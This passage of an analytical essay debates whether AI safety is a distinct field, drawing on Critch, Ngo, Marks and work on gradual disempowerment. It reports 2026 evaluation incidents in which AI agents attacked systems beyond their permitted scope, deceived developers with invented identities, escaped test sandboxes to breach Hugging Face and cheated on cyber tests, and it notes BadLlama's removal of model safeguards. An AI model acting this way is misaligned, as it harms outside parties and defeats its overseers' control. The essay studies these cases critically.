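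Snover's instructions to engineers seem to require this. He tells them to learn the flaws of their components, decide which flaws matter in the setting, detect them when they appear and have some way of limiting the damage. He says that learning the flaws is the hardest step at present, because an AI model comes with no specification sheet, and that turning vague concerns into measurements is the most important unsolved problem in the area. This work is a technical research programme about models. Similarly, a theatre's fire safety depends on its exits, sprinklers and staff as well as its curtains, but somebody still has to test how easily the curtains burn, and expertise about exits can't replace that test.

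### Critch on research that is sure to help

Critch, who wrote *ARCHES* with Krueger, applies the argument to research in a LessWrong post. He addresses technical researchers who hope to find an area that is certain to help humanity, so that they need not worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He says no such area exists, not even technical AI safety or technical alignment. He presents the claim as two myths, drawing on about fifteen years of following debates about existential risk.

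Critch argues that people can misuse any advance in technical safety or alignment, so it is a myth that these advances are good for humanity whatever state humanity is in. An AI that obeys its user will help a user who is building an unsafe AGI, for example by writing code, which once sounded like science fiction and is now standard practice. Interpretability tools help developers understand what they are making, which speeds up development and may intensify a race. A truthful AI will give true answers to someone who wants to know how to build something dangerous.

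The other myth is that technical research falls on a spectrum from safety to capabilities, and that this is the same as a spectrum from making humanity safer to making AGI arrive sooner. Critch thinks safety advances almost always make AGI arrive sooner, because companies use them in their products, and sometimes make humanity less safe. He also denies that an earlier AGI is always worse. If AGI comes late, it may be able to exploit a huge stock of computing power all at once, so in some situations sooner could be safer.

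He offers no simple way to identify the good research. He says researchers have to build a "social model" of who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them. They also have to be careful with words. He says large alliances tend to form by getting people to treat "technical safety", "alignment", "security" and "existential safety" as one cause. He calls these "conflationary alliances".

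Readers proposed exceptions to Critch's claim. One suggested research on aligning AI with human flourishing rather than with a user's wishes. Critch shared the goal but replied that nobody could check whether such research would help without a model of how individuals, businesses and governments would use the results. Another reader suggested public demonstrations of danger, such as BadLlama, which showed how to get round the safeguards on Meta's Llama models. Someone answered that this work helps because the researchers published it, and that a shady company could use the same findings privately to evade the safeguards. These replies favour Critch, since the exceptions depended on what people do with the research.

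A more serious objection came from a commenter who accepted that an obedient AI might destroy the world. If disaster is much more likely to come from failing to give an AI the right goal than from an AI that obeys the wrong people, then research on obedience is a good bet, even for someone who pays no attention to politics and even if it brings AGI closer. On this view, Critch's conclusion follows from his own estimate of the risks and doesn't show an error in anyone's reasoning. But to judge that obedience to the wrong people is the smaller danger, one needs some idea of who those people will be and what they will want, so a researcher who ignores politics is relying on someone else's social model.

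Critch claims that no technical area is *sure* to help. Even if that is true, it gives little support to the conclusion that there is no separate field. Good locks protect stolen goods as well as honest people's property, but lockmaking is still a trade with its own technical problems. Critch explicitly declines to argue for or against any area of research. He wants researchers to think about how their work will be used.

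### The same test with different models

Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He thinks it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the wider system or how people deploy it. In his view, choosing between these takes skill, and blanket statements ruling out either do not help. This is sensible, but it leaves open how much the model contributes to safety. One direct way to find out is to keep the setting fixed and change the model.

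The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models in a simulation. It gave each model a security-testing task with limits on what it could attack, and counted how often the model completed a supply-chain attack outside those limits, planting malicious code in software that other programs depend on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never did so, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 per cent. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

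If only the surroundings mattered, these figures should have been about the same, so the strong version of the premise looks false. It is harder to say what about Astra made the difference, because Astra is also much more capable than Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI asked models to take over a well-defended simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none.

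A model completes an attack only if it attempts one and has the skill to succeed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Astra and Sol each attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, and that Astra succeeded in 97 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 21 per cent. The results would be almost exactly those that AISI published, even though the two models were equally inclined to break the rules. AISI does report that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate, which is some evidence that it was more inclined to break the rules, but skill may affect that rate too. A better test of inclination would count attempts, or compare equally able models that had been trained differently.

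The strong premise fails either way, because skill and inclination are both features of the model. The difference still affects what to do. If Astra is more inclined to exceed its instructions, better alignment training might fix that, but if it is only better at something all the models try, the inclination they share will become more dangerous with each new release.

The two models rank in the opposite order on OpenAI's own test, which it built after the breach at Hugging Face. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI reports that without the safeguards used in its products, Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

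| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed a simulated supply-chain attack outside the permitted scope | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| OpenAI: went beyond permitted targets on a hard or impossible task | 48% of cases | 0% of cases |
| AISI: took over the defended network | No runs | Every completed run |

Astra appears to be the safer model in OpenAI's figures but the less safe one in AISI's. These results are compatible because the tests differ. OpenAI wrote its test after a particular incident and has a commercial interest in the result. But its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. AISI's figures are also limited, because Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

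The reversal is better evidence for the mild version of the premise than the examples of laptops and hard disks are. Which model is safer depends on the setting, even though the model makes a large difference within each setting. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it means there may be no general answer to how much of the safety is due to the model. Similarly, penicillin cures one patient and may kill another who is allergic to it. Doctors therefore have to know about both the drug and the patient, and pharmacologists are still needed to study the drug.

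Other details of AISI's test show that the setting contributed to the results. AISI had turned off the classifiers that are supposed to block hacking in the released product, so the 29.2 per cent figure does not estimate what customers will experience. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might well have prevented some of the attacks. But when AISI changed the instructions to explicitly limit the test to a list of local targets, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

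### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the break-in was not the kind of misuse that Narayanan and Kapoor mainly discuss.

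Part of the cause lay in the agents. They left the test environment where their task was set, which a model more inclined to respect its limits would not have done. OpenAI apparently saw a fault there, since the test it built afterwards measures how a model reacts to a task it cannot easily complete by permitted means. Other evaluators had seen similar behaviour. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all the models AISI examined had cheated on its cybersecurity tests, but in different ways. Claude models tended to get round the restrictions of the sandbox, the sealed environment in which a test runs, while GPT-5 models mostly attacked other systems or searched the internet for answers. Since every model cheated, the cause may lie in such tests or in how companies train models in general, but the differences in method are easier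 to attribute to the particular models.

The test set-up was also at fault, because it included instructions to hack and failed to contain the agents. OpenAI chose to run capable attackers in that set-up, and the public learned of the breach from the victim, Hugging Face. In STAMP's terms, OpenAI seems to have drawn the system boundary in the wrong place. Hugging Face was a stakeholder because it had something to lose from the experiment, but it had not agreed to take part.

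The breach required both a weak sandbox and agents that tried to leave it. Neither fault would have caused harm alone, so dividing the blame into percentages would be pointless. A more useful question is which fault would be cheaper and more dependable to repair, though the two repairs are not independent. Help Net Security reports AISI's view that sandboxes and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. An engineer who wants to rely on these safeguards therefore still has to know how the model could defeat them.

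Other incidents that summer had a similar mixture of causes. During a test on 28 July, AISI's own agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was not at all surprised, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' classifiers. But AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found such behaviour in only 10 runs, so an open connection clearly wasn't enough to cause it. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, though these counts can't be turned into rates without knowing how many runs each model had. Determination also wasn't enough for an agent to succeed, since Mythos 5 never completed the challenge in the runs where it misbehaved. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity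 Challenges* (2026) lists human vigilance and the platforms' defences among the reasons.

Anthropic had a different problem in four incidents of its own. It says the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about missing context applies here too, although they described criminals who hide the context from a model, and these testers withheld it by accident. Better values alone might not stop an agent from breaking into a real company that it believes is imaginary, but a more cautious agent might have checked whether the company was real.

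All of these were tests for dangerous abilities, which nearly everyone counts as AI safety work, and they harmed or endangered outsiders because of how the organisations ran them. They are a very clear example of Critch's point. They also happened before there was a customer whose use of the product could be regulated, so a rule that applies only when a company releases an application would not have protected Hugging Face. This is a problem for Ng's proposal to concentrate on applications. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, had already complained that many proposed rules ignore the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely.

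The surroundings in these cases were also largely technical. Engineers have to seal the sandbox, check the network configuration and detect an agent that has left its assigned task, though managers have to decide to fund that work. Moving safety out of the model would therefore weaken the case for a separate field only if ordinary security engineers could do these jobs without special knowledge of AI. AISI's warning about models that get better at escaping is a reason to doubt that.

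A developer may combine the two approaches, as OpenAI did in response to another problem that summer. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during internal use, a model built to work for long periods did unwanted things that earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests. It then worked on the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and let users see and control more of what the model was doing. The work on alignment presumably made the model more useful too, since customers will pay more for an agent that they can leave unsupervised with their files for hours.

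## Whether safety research can be told apart from capabilities research

In older trades, it is normal for the same work to make a product both safer and more useful. Civil engineers, for example, treat making sure a bridge stays up as part of designing it. If AI is like this, safety research is part of doing AI research well. That would make the third premise of the argument for dissolving the field unsurprising, namely that nobody can reliably tell safety research from capabilities research.

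People have used the comparison for opposite purposes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, uses the bridge to call for safety work. Staying up is part of what we mean by a bridge, and he thinks control should likewise be part of what AI researchers mean by success. Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, compares AI to the jet engine instead. Engineers made jet engines reliable by building and refining them, and he expects AI to become safe in the same way, with no separate problem that needs its own field. Both men can be right about engineering. They disagree about whether the builders of AI will do the safety work as a matter of course, and the analogy can't settle that. Bridge builders do it because a collapse is obvious, the public knows whom to blame, and the builders can calculate what a beam will carry before the bridge opens.

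*How hard a problem is alignment?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares AI safety with past engineering projects by counting person-years of effort. By that measure, AI safety looks harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the work is done. An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, counted about 300 full-time technical safety researchers and at least 100,000 people working on machine learning, a ratio of roughly one to 300.

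Both counts assume that someone can tell which hours or people belong to safety. A steam boiler's safety valve is easy to classify because it adds nothing to the engine's power. Better steel is harder to classify because it keeps the boiler from bursting but also lets the owner run it at a higher pressure. How easily AI safety research can be counted therefore depends largely on whether most of it only makes systems safer, like the valve, or also makes them more capable, like the steel.

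### How alignment research built the chatbot

Richard Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) argues at length that alignment researchers did a great deal over the past decade to make AI more capable, and that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result. Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and joined OpenAI in 2021, and he includes himself among the people he criticises.

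As he sums it up, the alignment community's plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities. Some of his commenters refined this by asking how well aligned AI is at each level of capability, rather than in each year. By that measure, a technique could make powerful AI arrive a year sooner and still count as a success if the AI behaved better when it arrived than it otherwise would have.

Ngo thinks the plan at first had little influence on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2015 Soares described its research as guided by the question of what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. A researcher can answer that without forecasting how companies will use the answer. The plan began to matter more when researchers, influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, started to justify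 each project by its expected consequences. The future might go in many ways, and a clever researcher can usually find a scenario in which the project they want to do helps.

Around 2018, alignment researchers were discussing several proposals for scalable oversight, including one each from Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike. Irving's was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. But the three of them and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, set about building reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they judged better. The work began with simple behaviour in toy environments, moved on to language models, and culminated in OpenAI's InstructGPT. Ngo thinks someone with foresight who cared only about capabilities would have done very little in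 these papers differently. Amodei also pushed to make the language models larger. One of his reasons was that people needed a model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values.

WebGPT, a version of GPT that could browse the internet, was even harder to classify as alignment research. Ngo remembers John Schulman, who was working on it, arguing roughly that it counted as an alignment project because models able to look things up would be more honest. That was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which someone on the team described to Ngo as WebGPT without the web. ChatGPT's launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

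Much the same happened at the other two companies in Ngo's history. At DeepMind, Irving led the development of Sparrow, a model trained with RLHF. The title of the Sparrow paper promised improved alignment, and the work was important for Google's later Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said that it took RLHF to build a real chatbot. In its first paper, Anthropic set out to train a language assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed yet, so the company was inventing the thing it proposed to align.

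Readers have corrected parts of this history. Ngo had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, which did much to persuade academics that AGI was plausible. He withdrew the claim when commenters reported that the paper had stayed unpublished for about six months. He also learned that Yudkowsky had admired an early paper in the RLHF series, on summarising text. Yudkowsky liked that the researchers had realised their method would break down if they pushed it too hard, and had measured how much. Ngo said this made him somewhat more inclined to think the work had been a reasonable bet at the time.

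The summarising paper contains both safety and capabilities research. Its training method led to better products, and its measurement showed when people should distrust that method. A reader can classify each finding, even though the paper as a whole doesn't fit under one heading.

### A small model that people preferred

Christiano and Ngo disagree about how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on examples of good dialogue, without ratings. Ngo replies with a result from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. The people OpenAI employed to judge answers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. If that comparison is fair, the new training did more to please users than a hundredfold increase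 in size.

The result counts against Christiano only if the larger model had also learned from good examples. Ngo says it had, but in a bracket he added to OpenAI's sentence, which mentions only a GPT-3 model. If the larger model was plain GPT-3, which did not follow instructions, the result shows that teaching a model to follow instructions helps enormously, but not that ratings teach this better than examples do. Beth Barnes, another researcher, objected that the small model had trained on the judgements of OpenAI's raters, so it may have learned to please those raters in particular. Ngo first thought this made little difference to his point, but later granted that it could shrink the effect a good deal.

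InstructGPT's raters were measuring two things at once, because an answer that people prefer is more useful to them and usually closer to what they meant. If alignment means getting a system to do what its users intend, InstructGPT was a real success at alignment, and OpenAI could sell it for the same reason. But a rater's preference is poor evidence of alignment in the older sense that Krueger recalls, which included trust, because raters can only judge what they are able to check.

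### Going faster for the sake of safety

The argument that speeding up AI is itself a safety measure made safety research even harder to tell apart from capabilities research. It rests on the idea of an overhang, a stock of unused resources that could make progress suddenly very fast. If researchers learn to build a powerful system cheaply while plenty of chips and money are available, somebody can scale it up at once. Proponents recommend using up the easy gains now, so that later progress is slower. Christiano wrote that low investment in AI agents leaves "dry tinder" for later. He also preferred a world where training a transformative AI costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion, because the cheaper world has more room for a sudden jump.

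Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the world's stock of chips doubles every year whatever happens, and that researchers will discover how to build a dangerous AI in either 2028 or 2032. If they discover it in 2032, they can immediately use sixteen times as many chips for it as they could have in 2028. If they discover it in 2028, the supply of chips takes four years to grow that much, which gives people time to study the AI, pass laws and repair what goes wrong, but the danger arrives four years sooner.

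Ngo finds this reasoning slippery. On the simplest model of progress, things take time, so whoever starts earlier gets further. He mainly objects that people chose which input to speed up and assumed that a shortage of something else would slow progress down. One person worked on algorithms, another on investment, another on visas for AI researchers, until hardly any shortage was left. Hardware was the best remaining candidate, but he thinks it looks weak too, given that AI investment made up 39 per cent of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. In my example, this challenges the assumption that the stock of chips doubles every year "whatever happens". If early success leads investors to build chip factories, the stock will grow faster than that. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, once told Ngo that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang. Ngo later heard that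 Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase it.

A commenter replied that Ngo had attacked a different argument. Defenders of the overhang argument never denied that working now brings powerful AI sooner, but claimed that progress would be slower at the dangerous level of capability, when each month matters most. This could hold even if AI comes to improve itself through better software alone, since it would have fewer chips to work with. The same commenter conceded that impressive demonstrations attract investment in hardware, which may undermine the argument. Another thought progress would probably be fastest when that investment was growing fastest, in which case the attempt to use up the overhang came at about the worst time. A reader who had once found the argument extremely convincing said recent events were reasonable evidence against it.

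For sorting research, whether the overhang argument is sound matters less than how much work it would allow to count as safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition classifies a project by its aim, so building a more capable model counts as AI safety if the builder sincerely believes the argument. A funder can therefore learn almost nothing from this classification about what the builder will produce.

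In the comments, Ngo suggested a blunter scheme that sorts work by its distance from the problem. He thinks MIRI's work went directly at the hard parts of alignment, as did Christiano's before he joined OpenAI. RLHF was one step removed, because it was meant to make direct work possible later. Amodei's larger models were two steps removed, because they were meant to help with work like RLHF. Each step requires its own forecast of what other people will do next. Ngo complains that the direct work mostly never followed, but the community kept treating the distant work as a central example of alignment research.

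### Ways of sorting

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, tried to measure the overlap between safety and capabilities research. It scores a set of models on general capabilities and on a safety benchmark, then checks whether the two scores correlate. One of the paper's authors reported under Ngo's post that about half the safety benchmarks they tested correlated highly with general capabilities, including benchmarks for alignment with human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. The paper recommends that people who propose a safety benchmark publish this correlation rather than only argue that the benchmark is relevant to safety.

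The result supports the critics on half the benchmarks and counts against them on the rest, where more capable models did not reliably score better. It also has limits as a way of sorting research. If companies train their most capable models most carefully, capability and good behaviour will rise together even when they come from different people's work. A low correlation also doesn't guarantee that research on a benchmark has no effect on capabilities, because the test compares scores, not the projects that raised them. The result also covers only models from 2024 or earlier. Another commenter asked for data on models from 2025 and 2026, which would be valuable now that developers train models to act on their own for long periods.

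Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, gave Ngo the most detailed reply. He agrees that there is no deep natural division between capabilities and alignment. Anyone who studies one will run into questions about the other, and he thinks researchers who avoid those questions do worse science. His example is the complaint that Christiano worked on RLHF when he wanted something better. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debating helped or only the human judgements that debate also uses. They needed to try RLHF, the simpler method, first for comparison.

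Yet Marks does sort projects in practice. He says a company can often reassign researchers who don't care much about safety to the alignment work that goes into its products, which suggests one test is whether the company would have had the work done anyway. He also asks himself whether it would be good for every AI developer to know his results. If it would, that is some evidence that he isn't merely helping Anthropic win. He admits that he publishes less than he used to. Some of the unpublished work is dull and some would reveal how Anthropic trains its models, but some makes the models more commercially valuable, and he would have to fight colleagues to release it. Ngo sees that difficulty as a symptom of the problem he describes.

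Another commenter, Raemon, cited a distinction between legible and illegible safety problems made by Wei Dai, who has long written on these subjects. A problem is legible if it is easy enough to understand that company leaders and politicians notice it. A chatbot that ignores its instructions is an example, because customers complain the same day. A model that would deceive its overseers only when sure it would get away with it is an illegible problem, because it might bring no complaints until very late.

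Raemon argues that companies will eventually solve the legible problems because they have good commercial reasons to. Solving them early, he says, brings the next stage of AI forward, so people get no more time to use the solutions than they would have had anyway, and fewer years to think about the illegible problems. He concludes that commercially useful safety work is probably worse than useless unless there is a specific argument to the contrary. One reader supported him by pointing out that a company can't deploy a model it can't align, so without this research the same products would have arrived later, rather than on the same dates but with worse behavior.

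Another commenter noticed that the argument blurs two degrees of legibility. A problem may be clear enough for one company to work on it long before it is clear enough for the whole world to stop until it is solved. Raemon's claim about having the same amount of time holds only if the world stops. Otherwise, starting early on a legible problem could still determine whether it gets solved. The commenter accepted the weaker conclusion that one more researcher makes less difference to a legible problem than one would expect, and that making problems legible is valuable.

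This weaker version is the most useful rule in the discussion, and it doesn't require a separate set of methods for safety. To apply it, safety researchers ask who will do the work if they don't. The answer can change, so the same project may be worth a safety researcher's time one year and not the next. After the breach at Hugging Face, for example, nobody had to persuade OpenAI's managers that an agent might leave its sandbox. New organisations can also choose neglected work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, describes Sequent, a non-profit that researchers from AISI's alignment team and the start-up Timaeus founded because "alignment is not on track". Sequent plans a portfolio of under-resourced research bets, which it hopes will give people more confidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

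### What the acceleration bought

Even if the critics are right that most alignment research has sped up AI development, it might still have been worth doing. Marks accepts many of Ngo's examples of alignment work that made AI more valuable and so attracted investment. He thinks this was bound to happen, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are failures of alignment, so a technique isn't condemned just because it sped up development. He thinks Ngo's account lacks a careful estimate of the benefits.

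He says things could be worse in several ways. Current models are capable of a lot of damage but mostly don't cause it. They write out something like their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks that can't be scored automatically, such as investigating why an AI misbehaved. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but he attributes most of this to luck and doubts that anyone can reliably estimate what would have happened otherwise.

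If nobody can make that estimate, Ngo can't use it either, and he says he isn't confident that accelerating AI was bad for the world. He claims only that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power. A commenter objected that the people he criticises never promised to avoid all acceleration. They thought other benefits could outweigh it, so to show that they had failed by their own standards, he would have to weigh those benefits against the harm. Ngo replied that he is concerned with the quality of the reasoning. Arguments about what would have happened otherwise are so hard to check that he would treat them as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them had shown unusual integrity. The commenter thought this rule was too strict, because it would exclude many plausible ways of doing good along with the excuses.

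Somebody else argued that a project which creates a unit of capabilities research for every unit of safety research still improves on the status quo. By the old head count of 300 safety researchers and 100,000 other people, adding 300 to each group would double the first and increase the second by only 0.3 per cent. Someone pointed out in reply that nobody knows how to recognise a unit of either. If Ngo's history is right, a small number of alignment researchers also contributed far more to capabilities than their share of the field would suggest, and the calculation would give a very different result.

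Work on automating alignment research makes safety and capabilities research even harder to tell apart. Marks describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe. For this to work, no generation may seize power or sabotage the work, and each must be good enough at the research to help substantially, so the safety plan itself requires more capable AI. Ngo objects that an AI that improves at alignment research will improve at capabilities research in almost the same way. He thinks such a programme, had it existed a few years ago, could easily have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Supporters reply that the two skills might diverge in some circumstances, and that the programme would help in those. One commenter who has worked at OpenAI found this argument too tenuous and wished people would stop.

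### Common methods and different aims

In his exchange with Marks, Ngo compared the present to the years before the First World War, when he imagines the leaders of each country had plausible-sounding reasons to arm. Marks liked the analogy and extended it to the war itself. He suggested that some safety researchers are like medics, who wish the war would end and treat the wounded in the meantime. Others are more like an engineer who works on aiming weapons, hoping to spare civilians but knowing that better aim will also make his army more effective. Ngo thinks the engineer describes Marks's own position very well.

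This engineer may sit beside a colleague who wants only to win the war. They use the same instruments, solve the same equations and celebrate the same improvement in accuracy, but their aims differ, and the difference appears when they have to choose what to build. If a new fuse would kill more soldiers and more civilians, the colleague will want to build it and the engineer won't. Overlap in methods therefore doesn't show that the aims are the same, though it does mean that an outsider who watches them on an ordinary day can't tell which man is which, and that the well-intentioned one may deceive himself for years without meeting a test.

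One possible difference is in what researchers decline to do. At a retreat in early 2023, Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague discussed several ideas, including giving language models space to think, as people use a whiteboard. The group judged that these ideas would mainly advance capabilities, wrote nothing about them, and went on with its theoretical work. MIRI made its research private by default for a similar reason. A commenter who was at OpenAI at the time of WebGPT says he told everyone involved that the honesty argument for it was bad.

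These are people's own accounts of their good judgement, and, as Kulveit complains, nobody gets much credit for a paper he didn't write. Someone proposed that researchers publish a hash of each dangerous idea, a short code computed from the text, so they could later prove they had thought of it first. Another reader under Ngo's post had considered this but given up, because writing an idea down well enough to prove anything takes too much work. But if even some of the accounts are true, informed people could sometimes tell in advance what a project would mainly produce. The failures in Ngo's history would then be due more to the rewards for sorting research wrongly than to the impossibility of sorting it.

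Ngo concludes that "alignment research" is no longer worth using as a rallying cry, and he thinks "AI safety" is an even worse term. But he still thinks some version of the alignment problem is real and extremely important, and that most of the intellectual progress on it comes from people close to the community he criticises. He would rather support deep scientific research by people of high integrity. One reader found no practical rule in this for doing alignment research without improving capabilities. Such a rule seems unlikely to exist, since a deep understanding of intelligence would presumably help anyone who wanted to build more of it. MIRI's secrecy suggests that theorists have worried about this too. Critch's view that no technical area is sure to help seems to apply to Ngo's alternative as well.

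The premise that nobody can reliably tell safety research from capabilities research is therefore largely true of research that improves current products, but less true of work on problems that companies have no reason to notice. Even where the premise is true, it applies only to the research, not to its results. People who disagree about almost everything else still distinguish what an AI can do from whether it does what they want. Marks observes that very clever models are valuable even when they aren't especially well aligned. According to the newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that capabilities are developing rapidly and that alignment is not keeping pace, which could not happen if alignment were just another name for capability.

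LeCun could accept the distinction and still expect ordinary development to produce both. Some researchers have moved towards that view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thinks current strategies will be enough to keep AI under human control. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article replies that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

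## What would remain unsolved if AI did what its operators wanted

The fourth premise of the argument for dissolving the field is that much of the danger would remain even if ordinary development produced AI systems that do what their operators want, as optimists expect. An obedient AI could still carry out a coup for someone who wanted one. Several writers also describe dangers that could arise even if nobody meant any harm and companies, governments and private citizens each got what they asked for. These dangers are the main reason people speak of managing an AI transition, and not only of making AI safe.

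### Why institutions look after people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. They use "alignment" for the degree to which any system gives people what they want, so a market or a government can be aligned. They think people keep these systems aligned partly by explicit means, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies, and partly implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.

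Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. A customer can buy one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and the customer has money because somebody wants his work too. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. This arrangement usually keeps people fed, though nobody designed it to be kind to them. Kulveit and colleagues think its importance is easy to miss because nobody has seen an economy without it.

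States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and they may refuse an order or let the government fall. Ideologies also depend on people, since one that destroys its followers tends to die out with them.

AI could remove all of these needs. Someone using a calculator still has to know which sums to do, but an AI may be able to work that out too. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for machines. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it harder to keep people in those jobs. None of this requires a sudden jump in ability or an AI that wants power.

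Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay comfortable and may even become richer, but they have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say this could end in extinction, and they quote Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that people would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that killed everyone. That is one researcher's judgement, and the mechanism could be real even if the figure is far too high.

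### A country that no longer needs its taxpayers

A loss in one system can weaken the others. Suppose ten million workers each pay $10,000 a year in tax and companies pay another $25 billion, so the government has $125 billion to spend. If one in ten workers strikes for a year, the government loses $10 billion, or 8 per cent of its income, so it has a financial reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content.

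AI then takes over nearly all the work. AI companies pay $300 billion in tax, and the government gives each of the 10 million former workers $20,000 a year, which costs $200 billion, so nobody goes hungry. But the citizens have lost their economic leverage over the government, and it has gained leverage over them. A strike by one in ten of them would cost it nothing, because they no longer have jobs, and it could save $20 billion a year by ending their payments.

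The government has also become more dependent on the companies. If ten of them pay equal shares of the tax, any one of them can threaten to leave and take a tenth of the government's income with it. It can ask for weaker regulation in return for staying, and spend some of its profits on persuading voters to support the change. This can happen even though every AI in the story does what its operator wants. The tax office's AI calculates the right amounts, the companies' AIs earn money legally, and the police's AI follows the courts' instructions.

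Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Protecting people's incomes through the state makes them depend more on the state, just when it has less reason to look after them. Voters can still remove the government, but that safeguard depends on their being well informed. If the state regulates AI-made propaganda, it gains power over what voters hear. If voters get more direct control over the state instead, propaganda will have more effect on policy.

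The paper's historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and can't strike, and governments still treat many of them generously because they vote. This suggests that explicit influence, such as voting, can be enough for a group that the economy doesn't need. The example is weaker evidence about a whole population, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the state still needs those workers.

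Nobody in the example is under an AI's command, which may be why such cases fit awkwardly into discussions of loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites Bales, who distinguishes domination by AI from two other kinds of disempowerment. In incapacitation, AI undermines people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI plays the key part in deciding humanity's future. The former workers have suffered some incapacitation, because they can no longer earn a living. They would also be disenfranchised if ministers and company directors left the important decisions to AI.

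### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this leave out conflict. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, and none of them includes people noticing the damage and organising against it. He thinks these accounts treat technology as the main actor and underrate what people do in response.

Jedlička also points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and take out their money. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could cause an upheaval before AI can do those jobs. He calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity".

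The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They therefore explain why resistance might fail, but they don't estimate how strong it would be.

Much depends on when people resist, because a strike works only while someone needs the strikers' labor. In one of the paper's simplified models, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, people will have the most leverage while wages are still rising and they have little reason to complain. Jedlička's point about expectations would then matter a great deal, because people would have to resist out of fear of a loss they hadn't yet suffered.

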